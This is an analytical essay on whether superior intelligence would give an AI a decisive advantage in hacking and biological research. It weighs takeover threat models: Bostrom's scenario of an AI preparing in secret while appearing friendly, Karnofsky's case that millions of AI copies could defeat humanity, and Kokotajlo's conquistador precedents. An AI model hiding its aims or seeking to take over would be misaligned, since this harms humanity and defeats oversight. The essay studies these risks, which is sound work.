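# Whether greater intelligence would give an AI a strategic advantage in hacking and biological research

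## What the claim says

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe assume that greater intelligence would lead to power. According to these arguments, a system much smarter than people would come up with better plans and inventions, which would let it get its way even when people opposed it. Two common examples are hacking and biological research. The system could break into large numbers of computers and use them for its own purposes, or it could design a pathogen or a vaccine long before human scientists could.

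The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, extended the argument to say that greater intelligence would also bring power. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* answers the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun or a lot of money by arguing that intelligence produced both. According to the FAQ, a superintelligent machine could hack into vulnerable networks, use the captured computers for extra computing power, and run experiments to understand the world better than people can, all faster than anyone could respond.

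The claim assumes that progress is limited largely by intelligence. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. If he is right, more brain power speeds up nearly everything. But if a field is limited by laboratory time or permits, being smarter mostly helps a scientist get ready for them sooner, and the scientist still has to wait.

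In *Four Background Claims* (2015), Nate Soares set out the premises of MIRI's work. Of these, he was least certain whether an AI could gain a decisive advantage, though he still expected the answer to be a clear "yes". He reasoned that technologically superior groups have often dominated their rivals, that many possible technologies remain unbuilt, and that people coordinate more slowly and less well than software could.

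### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to find actions that achieve goals across many situations. The FAQ uses a similar definition from the AI researcher Shane Legg: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Intelligence differs from knowledge and power. For example, a tourist may know the bus timetable by heart, but needs intelligence to find another way to the station when the drivers strike, and money, a form of power, to pay for the trip.

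A superintelligence is a system far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, set a much higher standard in *From AGI to ASI*. Their system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so in a tenth of the time or less. They add that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

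An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running programs, to reach a goal. For example, while a chatbot can explain how to book a flight, an agent can open the airline's site, book the seat, and try another card if the payment fails.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working program that uses the flaw. Root access is full control of a computer, including the power to read, change or run anything on it. Many vulnerabilities are "local", which means that the intruder must already be able to run programs on the machine. Genewein and colleagues include an example involving local vulnerabilities in their list of things that current AI can do at steep cost. OpenAI's models found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and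 drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could turn limited use of a computer into something closer to full control.

In biological research, an experimental bottleneck is a limit on the speed of progress set by how long real-world tests take, however good the ideas are. MIRI's *The Problem* illustrates this with a car that goes a hundred times faster but doesn't let anyone shop for groceries a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the store.

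A strategic advantage is a lead in ability or resources that lets one party get its way against opposition. For example, a supermarket chain has one if it can undercut the corner shop. The advantage is decisive if the lead is large enough to overcome all rivals together. The supermarket chain would have a decisive advantage if it could drive every other grocer out of business and keep new ones from opening.

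### Bostrom's six abilities

"Smarter" is vague, and Bostrom tried to make it more precise in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He picked out six abilities that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world, and called them superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter on these abilities, lists how he thought an AI would use each one.

| Ability | What it would be for |
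|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
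| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Biology is not named, but it belongs mostly under technology research. An AI can also use one ability to gain others. For example, an AI that was strong only at AI research might use that skill to build the social skills it lacked. Bostrom's takeover scenario starts this way. Researchers build a system that becomes the main force behind its own improvement and acquires whichever abilities it was missing. It then prepares in secret while appearing friendly, and later acts openly.

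Bostrom's condition is demanding, since an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capability of the rest of global civilization. A system that finds more software flaws than any human team would not yet have the hacking superpower. It would have to outdo all the security companies and intelligence agencies combined, including the AI systems they use. This threshold rises whenever defenders get better tools. In biology, the comparison would be with the whole pharmaceutical industry and the universities, including their laboratories and staff.

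Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, thinks that focusing on all-round superiority misses some dangers, because an AI might be dangerous with only a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or biological warfare, and be mediocre at the rest. How skilled it would have to be at biological attack, for example, to pose a major risk depends on how skilled the world is at biological defence. He also points out that someone authorized to launch a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without unusual intelligence, so power and intelligence don't always go together.

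### Five links

Stated in one breath, the claim sounds like a single step. It has at least five links:

1. Better thinking. The system reasons better or faster than the people, and the other systems, at work on the same problem.
2. Better plans or designs. The extra thinking yields something that the others did not find.
3. Designs that pass tests in the world. The thing works outside the system's calculations.
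4. Control of machines, materials or people. The system, or whoever directs it, can put the thing to use at scale.
5. A lead that rivals cannot cancel. Nobody copies it, repairs the damage or hits back in time to matter.

Failure at any step defeats the attempt. Suppose an AI system tries to take over a large company's computers. It may be brilliant at mathematics but only ordinary at reading unfamiliar software, so its intelligence doesn't help with this task. It may read the software superbly and find no usable flaw because none exists. It may write an exploit that works on its own copy of the program but crashes on the company's machines, which are configured differently. If the exploit works, the system may get root access to ten thousand office computers that are of little use to it, because they are too weak to run a large AI model and have no connection to the company's bank. If it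 does reach something valuable, the staff may notice, disconnect the network and restore it from backups, while the software's maker sends a fix to all its other customers.

Greater intelligence might not give an AI a lasting lead in developing a vaccine. A system might predict the shapes of molecules very well but guess no better than an experienced immunologist how a whole human body will respond, perhaps because nobody has collected the necessary data. It might choose the same design the experts had already chosen, or a new one that protects animals but fails in volunteers. A successful vaccine would still need a licence and a factory, and the factory may have no free capacity until the following year. By then, a competitor may have an equally good product.

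Hacking and biological research differ most in testing. A hacker can often try an exploit on a copy of the target's software and learn the result in minutes. A vaccine trial has to wait for immune systems to respond, and often for people to be exposed to the disease. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, makes the same distinction based on materials, because biological weapons need a wet lab (a laboratory that handles real biological material), whereas cyberweapons need only a computer. Extra intelligence should therefore help more in hacking, at least until someone starts fixing the vulnerabilities.

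MIRI's essay *The Problem* responds to the objection that slow tests would cancel the advantage of faster thinking. It asks the reader to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal, so that each week gives them about two hundred years. The essay equates this with two hundred years of scientific progress, but concedes that technology would not necessarily arrive ten thousand times sooner, because development requires tests. MIRI argues that good thinkers need fewer tests. Web developers try several designs a day because testing them is easy, while the designers of a space probe plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. A mind that fast, MIRI argues, could plan everything as carefully as a space probe. This is a fair reply to the claim that slow experiments cancel the advantage altogether.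 It is weaker against the narrower point that some tests have a minimum length, because cutting ten trials to one does not shorten the trial that remains.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, put more weight on control. They describe a long causal chain between a rise in AI capability and an effect on society. They also think that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and should, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. People can keep, weaken or waive such limits, which include a bank's identity check and a drug regulator's licence. Sotala worries that people might relax them, giving an AI power without any need for hacking. Its developers might hand it control of a major corporation for profit, or follow its advice so faithfully that it effectively governs.

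As an invented example, if each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about 33 percent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). But an AI could try several routes at once, and only one has to work. Sotala makes this point about catastrophic risk generally, and MIRI makes it about takeover. Three independent routes at 33 percent each would give about a 70 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Real routes would not be fully independent, though. They rely on the same AI, so if it reasoned poorly they would all fail, and they face many of the same defenders.

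### Three strengths of the claim

People who agree that "intelligence gives an advantage" may mean very different things. The weakest version, which hardly anyone denies, is that a more intelligent system would do better than its rivals at some important tasks, such as finding software flaws.

Sotala calls a large advantage a "major strategic advantage", meaning a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts an event as catastrophic if it does serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and causes at least ten million deaths. The strongest version is the decisive advantage, which Bostrom associated with "complete world domination".

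An advantage can be large without being decisive, as it would be if an AI destroyed most of civilization and was itself destroyed in the process. To cause a catastrophe, an AI has to keep its lead only until the damage is done, but to dominate the world it also has to hold off everyone else afterwards. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

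The early atomic age shows that a large lead need not be decisive. The blogger pimpale recounts that for some years from the late 1940s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower balked at the number of dead, and the Soviets, with help from their spies, caught up. For this reason, pimpale's definition of a decisive advantage includes the plausible political will to use it, as well as the ability to stop all others from developing stronger technology. A human or machine without Eisenhower's scruples would meet this definition more easily. Pimpale also thinks a decisive lead is less likely if AI improves over months or years rather than hours, because several projects would then be improving at the same time.

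Much of the disagreement about AI's future comes from whether people accept the strongest version of the claim. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three camps, though they grant that many experts hedge between them. Two of the camps expect AI to give a decisive advantage. The "dominance" camp expects the first builder of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over everyone else, and the "extinction" camp expects similar power but thinks the AI will escape its builders' control. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work but denies that it will produce military technology that would let one actor prevail over all others.

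People often cite evidence for the weak version in support of the strong one, so it matters which links each piece of evidence bears on. Controlled tests, in which researchers give an AI system a problem and score the result, mainly provide evidence about better thinking and better designs. In hacking they also provide evidence about the testing link, since researchers can run an exploit and see whether it works. They are weaker evidence about control, because a practice network may have no defenders. Real break-ins provide some of the missing evidence, especially when there is a record of how fast the victims recovered. In biology, laboratory experiments with AI provide evidence about whether designs work and whether people can carry them out, and the histories of past vaccines and drugs show how long testing and manufacturing took. Researchers can then use mathematical models of slow experiments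 to estimate how much a faster thinker would gain.

A lead that rivals cannot cancel is the hardest step to observe, because no AI has ever held one against the whole world. Surveys and forecasts address this step, but they collect judgments rather than observations. Other evidence comes from comparisons with cases whose outcome is known, above all the rise of humans over the other apes. Such cases cover every step from thinking to lasting control, but they took place over a very long time and did not involve machines.

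## What animals, history and human ability show

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom begins his chapter on AI superpowers by attributing human dominance to a slightly wider set of mental abilities than other animals have. The human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. If such a modest difference made humans dominant, a machine as far above people in intelligence as people are above chimpanzees might gain at least as great an advantage.

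Early humans thought better than other apes and made better tools and plans, which they used to take land that no other ape has won back, though this happened only once.

### Brains and culture

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objected that the argument leaves out the much larger growth in brain size and complexity before humans appeared, which brought no comparable power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much bigger brain, but it doesn't rule over mice, which do very well for themselves. He adds that nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across species, so it's hard to say whether the step from ape to human, which looks modest by brain weight, was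 a modest step in intelligence.

MIRI replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis had credited Bostrom with stronger claims than Bostrom made, such as that intelligence could be infinite or bring omnipotence. MIRI may be right, but the point about brain size doesn't depend on those claims. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a more direct answer. Its page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* cites Davis's review and concedes that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power, but insists that there is a "clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees.

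Both sides could be right if there was a threshold. Bigger brains would have brought little extra power for a very long time, until one species crossed the threshold and gained enormous power. Davis's objection would then not refute the ape argument, but a single threshold in the past is no evidence that another one lies above human intelligence, or that an AI would cross it.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate because they learn from one another and build up knowledge over generations, and that a human alone is not especially good at surviving. His examples include the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had learned from the local people that a fern called nardoo was edible, but not how to prepare it safely. The local people were no cleverer than the explorers, but they had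 a recipe that no single person had worked out.

A participant in the reading group behind *Superintelligence 8* similarly asked why, if better transmission of culture made humans powerful, we should credit general intelligence rather than better ways of storing and passing on information. Another thought that the capabilities of humans 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. A third replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. That is a good reply, although the settlers of cold climates relied on clothing, fire and stone tools, which are also part of culture. Human brains have changed little in the last 20,000 years, while human power has grown enormously. The most natural reading is that intelligence let humans start accumulating knowledge, and that this accumulation then produced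 most of their power.

However, an AI system need not start from nothing, because a large model learns from much of what people have written before anyone uses it. Its developers can in principle pass whatever one copy learns to all the others by copying files, whereas a human apprentice takes years to learn a trade. So Henrich's view offers little reason to hope that AI would be held back by lacking a culture. If he is right, the advantage could come from sharing knowledge faster, and a large group of AI systems could outdo people even if none of them was much more intelligent than a person.

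Somebody has to obtain a result before anyone can share it. Much of human culture came from trial and error. AI systems studying a disease could share each finding instantly, but they would still have to wait for the next one.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that even AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. He leaves aside whether they would want to and asks what would happen if they worked together to do it.

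Karnofsky's estimate relies on training an AI model taking far more computing than running it, so the computers used for training can then run a great many copies. Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system takes about 10^30 FLOP to train and about 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the developer could instead run about 300 million copies for a year.

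He estimates that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The number could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values consistent with an early arrival, around 2036. He assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing in her central estimate. If it took ten times as much as he assumes and training took the same, the population would fall to 30 million. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would make the number larger, because training would need more computing too. The number of copies depends on how much computing training takes relative to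 running, and a system that needed a lot of computing to think well would have fewer copies.

He also assumes that each copy can do whatever a person can do while working remotely, that the owner devotes all the computers to running copies, and that the copies cooperate. A population of 300 million copies of one model would also be less varied than 300 million people. Some of the people would try odd ideas that nobody else would consider, but the copies may all share the same blind spot.

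People could also switch the computers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find a way around it, perhaps by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers for them. He compares the situation to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. The comparison helps show which tasks a large population would make easier. Millions of tireless remote workers could read an enormous amount of software. In biology they could read every paper, but they would soon plan more experiments than the world's laboratories could carry out.

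Thinking faster may decide a contest, even though Davis is right that it doesn't change what a machine can eventually work out. He says that "all that running faster does is to save you time". If one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can, provided its owner is willing to wait ten times as long. But if a company needs ten days to find a flaw in its own website and a thief finds it in one, the thief can exploit the flaw before the company knows about it.

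### Cortés and the Aztecs

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three historical cases to argue that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. The best-known case is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years had conquered an empire of several million people.

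The Spaniards had steel armour, horses and gunpowder, none of which the Aztecs had met before, but Kokotajlo doubts that this was enough to conquer Mexico. He thinks 500 local warriors would have failed if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. Kokotajlo attributes the difference to strategy and diplomacy. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his army.

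But Cortés had far more than 500 men when he won. Kokotajlo's own figures for the final assault in 1521 are about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards made up around 1 percent of the army, or less. On the blog of Oxford University Press (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo follows the historian Matthew Restall in calling the story of Cortés and only 500 Spaniards a myth. Local people served as guides and translators as well as warriors. They also had their own reasons to fight, according to Library Journal's review of Stefan Rinke's history *Conquistadors and Aztecs*, which describes a shifting set of deals and pacts. The city-state of Tlaxcala had considered rebelling before it took Cortés in, and it may have seen the Spaniards as useful allies in its own war. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

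Smallpox also reached the Aztecs before the final assault. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says it contributed to the collapse of their resistance. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett argued that Old World diseases were the main reason for the Spanish conquests in the Americas. He cited Africa, most of which Europeans failed to conquer until the late nineteenth century, he said, because Africans had immunity to those diseases.

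Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. His best reply to Barnett is the case of Afonso, a Portuguese commander who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more guns. Disease played no part, but he had better ships and more support from home than Cortés, and he was trying to hold ports rather than conquer empires.

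One popular explanation for the conquest, that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, comes from Spanish accounts written decades later, according to *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003). One of the first writers to print it, in 1552, was a chaplain to Cortés who had never been to the Americas. If true, this explanation would make the conquest look more like a victory of superior minds.

The conquest is therefore weak evidence about intelligence. There is no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs, and Kokotajlo attributes the Spaniards' skill to experience, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands. The conquest is better evidence about the fourth link, control of machines, materials or people, because it shows that a newcomer with few resources can gain an army by making itself useful to one side of an existing quarrel. Kokotajlo suggests that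 an AI takeover might look like a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers. This would require human divisions as deep as those in Mexico, and allies who misjudged the AI.

### Ability and income

If intelligence brings power, more intelligent people should have more power on average. Power is hard to measure, so researchers have mostly studied income.

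*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used Swedish records to compare about 59,000 men's scores on a cognitive test, taken at 18 or 19 for compulsory military service, with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45 (Fortune, 2023). Ability and wages rose together over most of the range. Above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a score that about one person in six reaches. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the group just below them.

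Prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Linköping University (2023) said in its summary that differences in standing between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability. Keuschnigg and his colleagues suspect that family background and luck decide who gets the very best jobs. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautioned that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

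The Swedish result did not replicate in Finland or Norway. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Marko Terviö repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts, measuring earnings at the same ages. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves were very similar. At the top, the Finnish curve got steeper instead of flattening, even though the Finnish data blur the very highest wages, which should have hidden some of the rise. Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. He then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to study more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Their abstract, reprinted by the blog Marginal Revolution in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports the same steep slope in both countries. The top percentile of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners.

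The two sets of results are more alike than they seem. In all three countries, the highest earners were clearly brighter than average but far from the brightest. Many bright men also earned little. In Finland, the top-scoring quarter of men at the tenth percentile of income did better on the test than the typical man at the eightieth.

The Swedish study also grouped men by income and then looked at their ability, which shows how clever the rich are rather than whether being cleverer makes people richer. Luck could decide which able men reach the very top, so that the richest look no brighter than the merely well-off even though every extra point of ability still helps. When Terviö instead grouped the Finns by test score, income rose with ability up to the highest scores.

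Intelligence may matter more for a country's success than for a person's. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does, while a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income. The proposed reason is that intelligence also benefits others, because people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more and coordinate better. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had plenty of people like him, built an empire.

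National test scores need more caution than conscript records. Many countries' samples are small or unrepresentative, and rich countries can afford the schools and food that raise scores, so some of the correlation probably comes from wealth raising scores rather than the reverse. But if Jones is right even in part, the main concern should be a large population of fairly bright AIs rather than a single brilliant one. Karnofsky reached much the same view by estimating how many copies of an AI could run at once.

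Patel mainly argues that power comes from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work with you. He observes that physicists are not running the world. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, not because of how well his brain works in isolation. Patel also warns against defining intelligence as success in achieving goals, because Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin could do almost anything he wanted, but only because people obeyed him.

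A commenter on Patel's essay replied that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding of the world with a politician's understanding of people, and run as thousands of copies with the same goal. No human combines these, so physicists' lack of political power may be weak evidence about such a system. It would still have to win people's trust or find ways to act without it. Hacking is one of the few such ways, since a stolen password works whether or not anyone trusts the thief, though only until somebody changes the password. Biological research offers fewer ways to act without trust, because suppliers, laboratory staff, regulators and trial volunteers all have to agree to take part.

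None of these studies includes anyone far outside the human range. The conscripts all had human brains and lifespans, and all needed sleep. Bostrom, borrowing from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that on a scale from mice to people, Einstein and the village idiot sit almost side by side. Davis calls this "true and important". A trait that matters little within a narrow range can matter a great deal outside it. Engine power hardly affects which commuter gets to work first when they all sit in the same traffic. A helicopter would be faster, but a car with ten times the horsepower would gain little. Neither the steep Finnish income curve nor the flat Swedish one shows whether a superintelligence would be more like the helicopter or the car.

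### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is one of the few activities in which people regularly face an opponent far better than any human. Chess programs are now so strong that people have no hope of beating them in an even game, so the developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free program, have trained versions that start with pieces missing. Games against these versions can measure how many missing pieces greater skill can make up for. By the usual rule of thumb, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

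Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, has played Leela at all three handicaps. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the scores. Two other sets of results come from Leela Chess Zero's developers, in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The table's ratings use the Elo scale, on which a typical grandmaster has about 2500. Bullet games allow each player a minute or so, blitz games a few minutes, and classical games an hour or more.

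| Piece given up | Opponent | Speed | Engine's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 88% (14 to 2) |
| Knight | Grandmaster Liang | Mixed | 68% (6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss) |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 68% (9.5 to 4.5) |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2714 | Blitz | 75% (39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses) |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | Classical | 71% (18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses) |
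| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | 50% (match drawn) |

Winning most of the games against players of grandmaster strength after giving up a rook is remarkable. Nakamura had expected the rook to matter more, and was surprised to lose by so much.

Much of the engine's advantage disappears, however, when people have time to check their moves. At classical speed, the engine scored about as well against ordinary tournament players as it had against elite ones at blitz. The developers estimate that the extra time lowered its performance by about 600 rating points, compared with the usual gap of about 500 between blitz and classical play. Liang lost six of ten blitz games with an extra knight and won none, but didn't lose any of the other four games in the match.

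When the engine plays without a rook, the objectively best moves lead to a slow defeat, so it wins by exploiting human weaknesses. Lichess, the website where people can play these versions, explains that the engine avoids exchanging pieces even when this worsens its position, because people often make mistakes later. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler found that playing the best moves mattered much less than keeping up the tension. In one month of online games in which the engine played without a knight, it took about 92 percent of the points from opponents with an average rating of 2389.

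The online figures probably overstate the engine's strength a little. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing carry on, and that people play too fast because the engine does.

Skill also has limits. In the discussion of the same post, an amateur describes playing the engine after it gave up both bishops and both knights. The amateur needed nine or ten games and about 40 minutes to win one, mostly by trading pieces and defending the rest, and concluded that a superhuman search is much more powerful when there is a lot to search through. With few pieces left, the engine had few moves, and a careful beginner could check them all for danger. The same should hold elsewhere. A clever intruder would have hardly any combinations to try on a disconnected computer running one locked-down program,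 compared with many on a sprawling company network.

Chess results are a poor basis for estimating how large an advantage intelligence would give in the real world. The rules of chess are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and pieces always go where the player puts them. Leela could easily play as many practice games against itself as its developers wanted before it met a grandmaster. Nobody can practise taking over a country, or test a vaccine on a million simulated people and trust the result. People facing an AI in the real world could also get help, change the rules or shut it down, which a chess player can't do during a game. However, the real world offers far more possible moves than chess, which should favour whoever is better at searching through them.

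### Whether rivals have the same AI

Nakamura also had to play without an engine. If he had used one as strong as Leela, the extra rook would have won him nearly every game. Chimpanzees had no humans to help them, and the Aztecs couldn't make gunpowder in time. In each case, the weaker side had no access to what made the other side strong. AI companies, by contrast, have competitors and sell access to their models, and defenders can use AI too.

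*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a paper against national races to build human-level AI, suggests that AI progress may be too smooth for a small lead to be decisive. On that view, if progress is divided into numbered levels, an AI at level 30 would dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who expect a decisive advantage tend to imagine that some level will beat every level below it, including the one just before. Kokotajlo's lesson from the conquistadors is nearly the opposite of the paper's, that being somewhat better can be enough. But the conquistadors had weapons the Aztecs had never seen, so Mexico isn't much of a test of what happens between near-equals.

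Rivals also have ways to catch up. They can pay for access to the leading model and train their own on its answers, which is called distillation. They can also steal the model's files. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced states, and they doubt that a few months' work would raise it to level four. A thief would still need enough computers to run the model and enough expertise to improve it. A government that feared falling hopelessly behind might instead sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

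Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that none of their points is conclusive. One counterargument is that AI might help companies secure their files. Another is that an AI that discovers better ways to train AI could pull further ahead with each round, leaving rivals no time to copy it. They reply that even then, the company or country in front might not benefit, because such fast progress would make it more likely to lose control of its own systems.

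Karnofsky doubts that competition would protect people at all. If AI systems everywhere were willing to cooperate against humans, their total number would matter, and it would make no difference whose computers they ran on. This is a fair point if they would cooperate, but if they served different owners or had different goals, they would be rivals too.

How much an AI lead helps depends on how long it takes to use. A developer that is six months ahead has plenty of time to search the world's most common software for flaws and exploit them before anyone else finds them. But six months might not be enough to finish trials of a new vaccine, and by the time the results came in, a competitor could have an AI just as good.

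## What mathematics says about the limits

A six-month lead is worth more in hacking than in vaccine research because vaccine tests take much longer. Simple mathematics shows how much this matters. It also shows limits unrelated to testing that greater intelligence would not remove.

### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by a small amount δ. After a time t, the error has grown to about δe^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some larger size Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives

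T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where T is how far ahead the forecaster can see and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, better measurements help surprisingly little. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ to the forecast, or about 6.9/λ. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, so the improvement buys ten more days. Another thousandfold improvement buys only another ten.

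The best-known example is the weather. Heninger and Johnson (2023) explain in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, the introduction to an AI Impacts investigation of chaos, that forecasts more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than the historical average. A superintelligence could build better instruments, but quantum physics leaves some uncertainty about every atom, and in a chaotic system that uncertainty eventually affects things large enough to see. Heninger and Johnson think this probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle. If so, even a superintelligence would struggle to control a person precisely for long.

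An intelligent system can still predict a lot about chaotic systems. We know that Paris will be warmer in July than in January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. Controlling a system also takes less foresight than predicting it. A cyclist can't forecast gusts ten minutes ahead, but stays upright by correcting for each one as it comes. Similarly, an AI trying to manipulate someone could watch their reactions and adjust, without knowing what they would do next month.

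Chaos offers little protection against hacking. Engineers design computers so that small electrical disturbances die out instead of growing, and a program usually does the same thing when it gets the same input. Biology is less orderly, and Genewein and colleagues list living organisms among the systems that may be impossible to simulate precisely enough. If so, experiments on them have to run in real time.

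### Problems too large to search

Some problems are hard because they have too many possible answers. Suppose a traveller wants to pack the most valuable set of items that will fit in a suitcase. Each item can go in or stay out, so every extra item doubles the number of combinations. Thirty items have about a billion combinations, and sixty have about a billion billion. A computer that tried them all would need to be about 1,000 times faster to handle ten more items in the same time.

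Genewein and colleagues list this kind of hardness among the limits on superintelligence, but add that it often applies only to the worst cases. Delivery companies routinely find good routes for their vans, though finding the best route can be extremely hard. Some supposed limits are only conjectures. For example, many computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, under which the time needed for certain search problems must grow exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of it produced by AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

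Other limits are proven. No program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop. A related result, Rice's theorem, implies that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it will ever trigger a given kind of flaw. This limits defenders more than attackers, because defenders would like a guarantee that their software is safe, while an attacker needs only one flaw in one program.

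These general limits are of little use for predicting what an AI could do in practice. Genewein and colleagues concede that their list doesn't make it easy to predict, for instance, whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. We would need to know how much of the necessary information is already available and how long it would take to collect the rest.

### How much a few observations can tell

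Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much a powerful mind could learn from very little data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see the stars begin to flicker, one each second. After about six weeks, they have received about four million bits of information, which turn out to encode a picture from another universe. They have ten years to study it before the next picture arrives, and after a few more pictures they have worked out much of that universe's physics. The aliens who sent the pictures think so slowly that hardly any time has passed for them.

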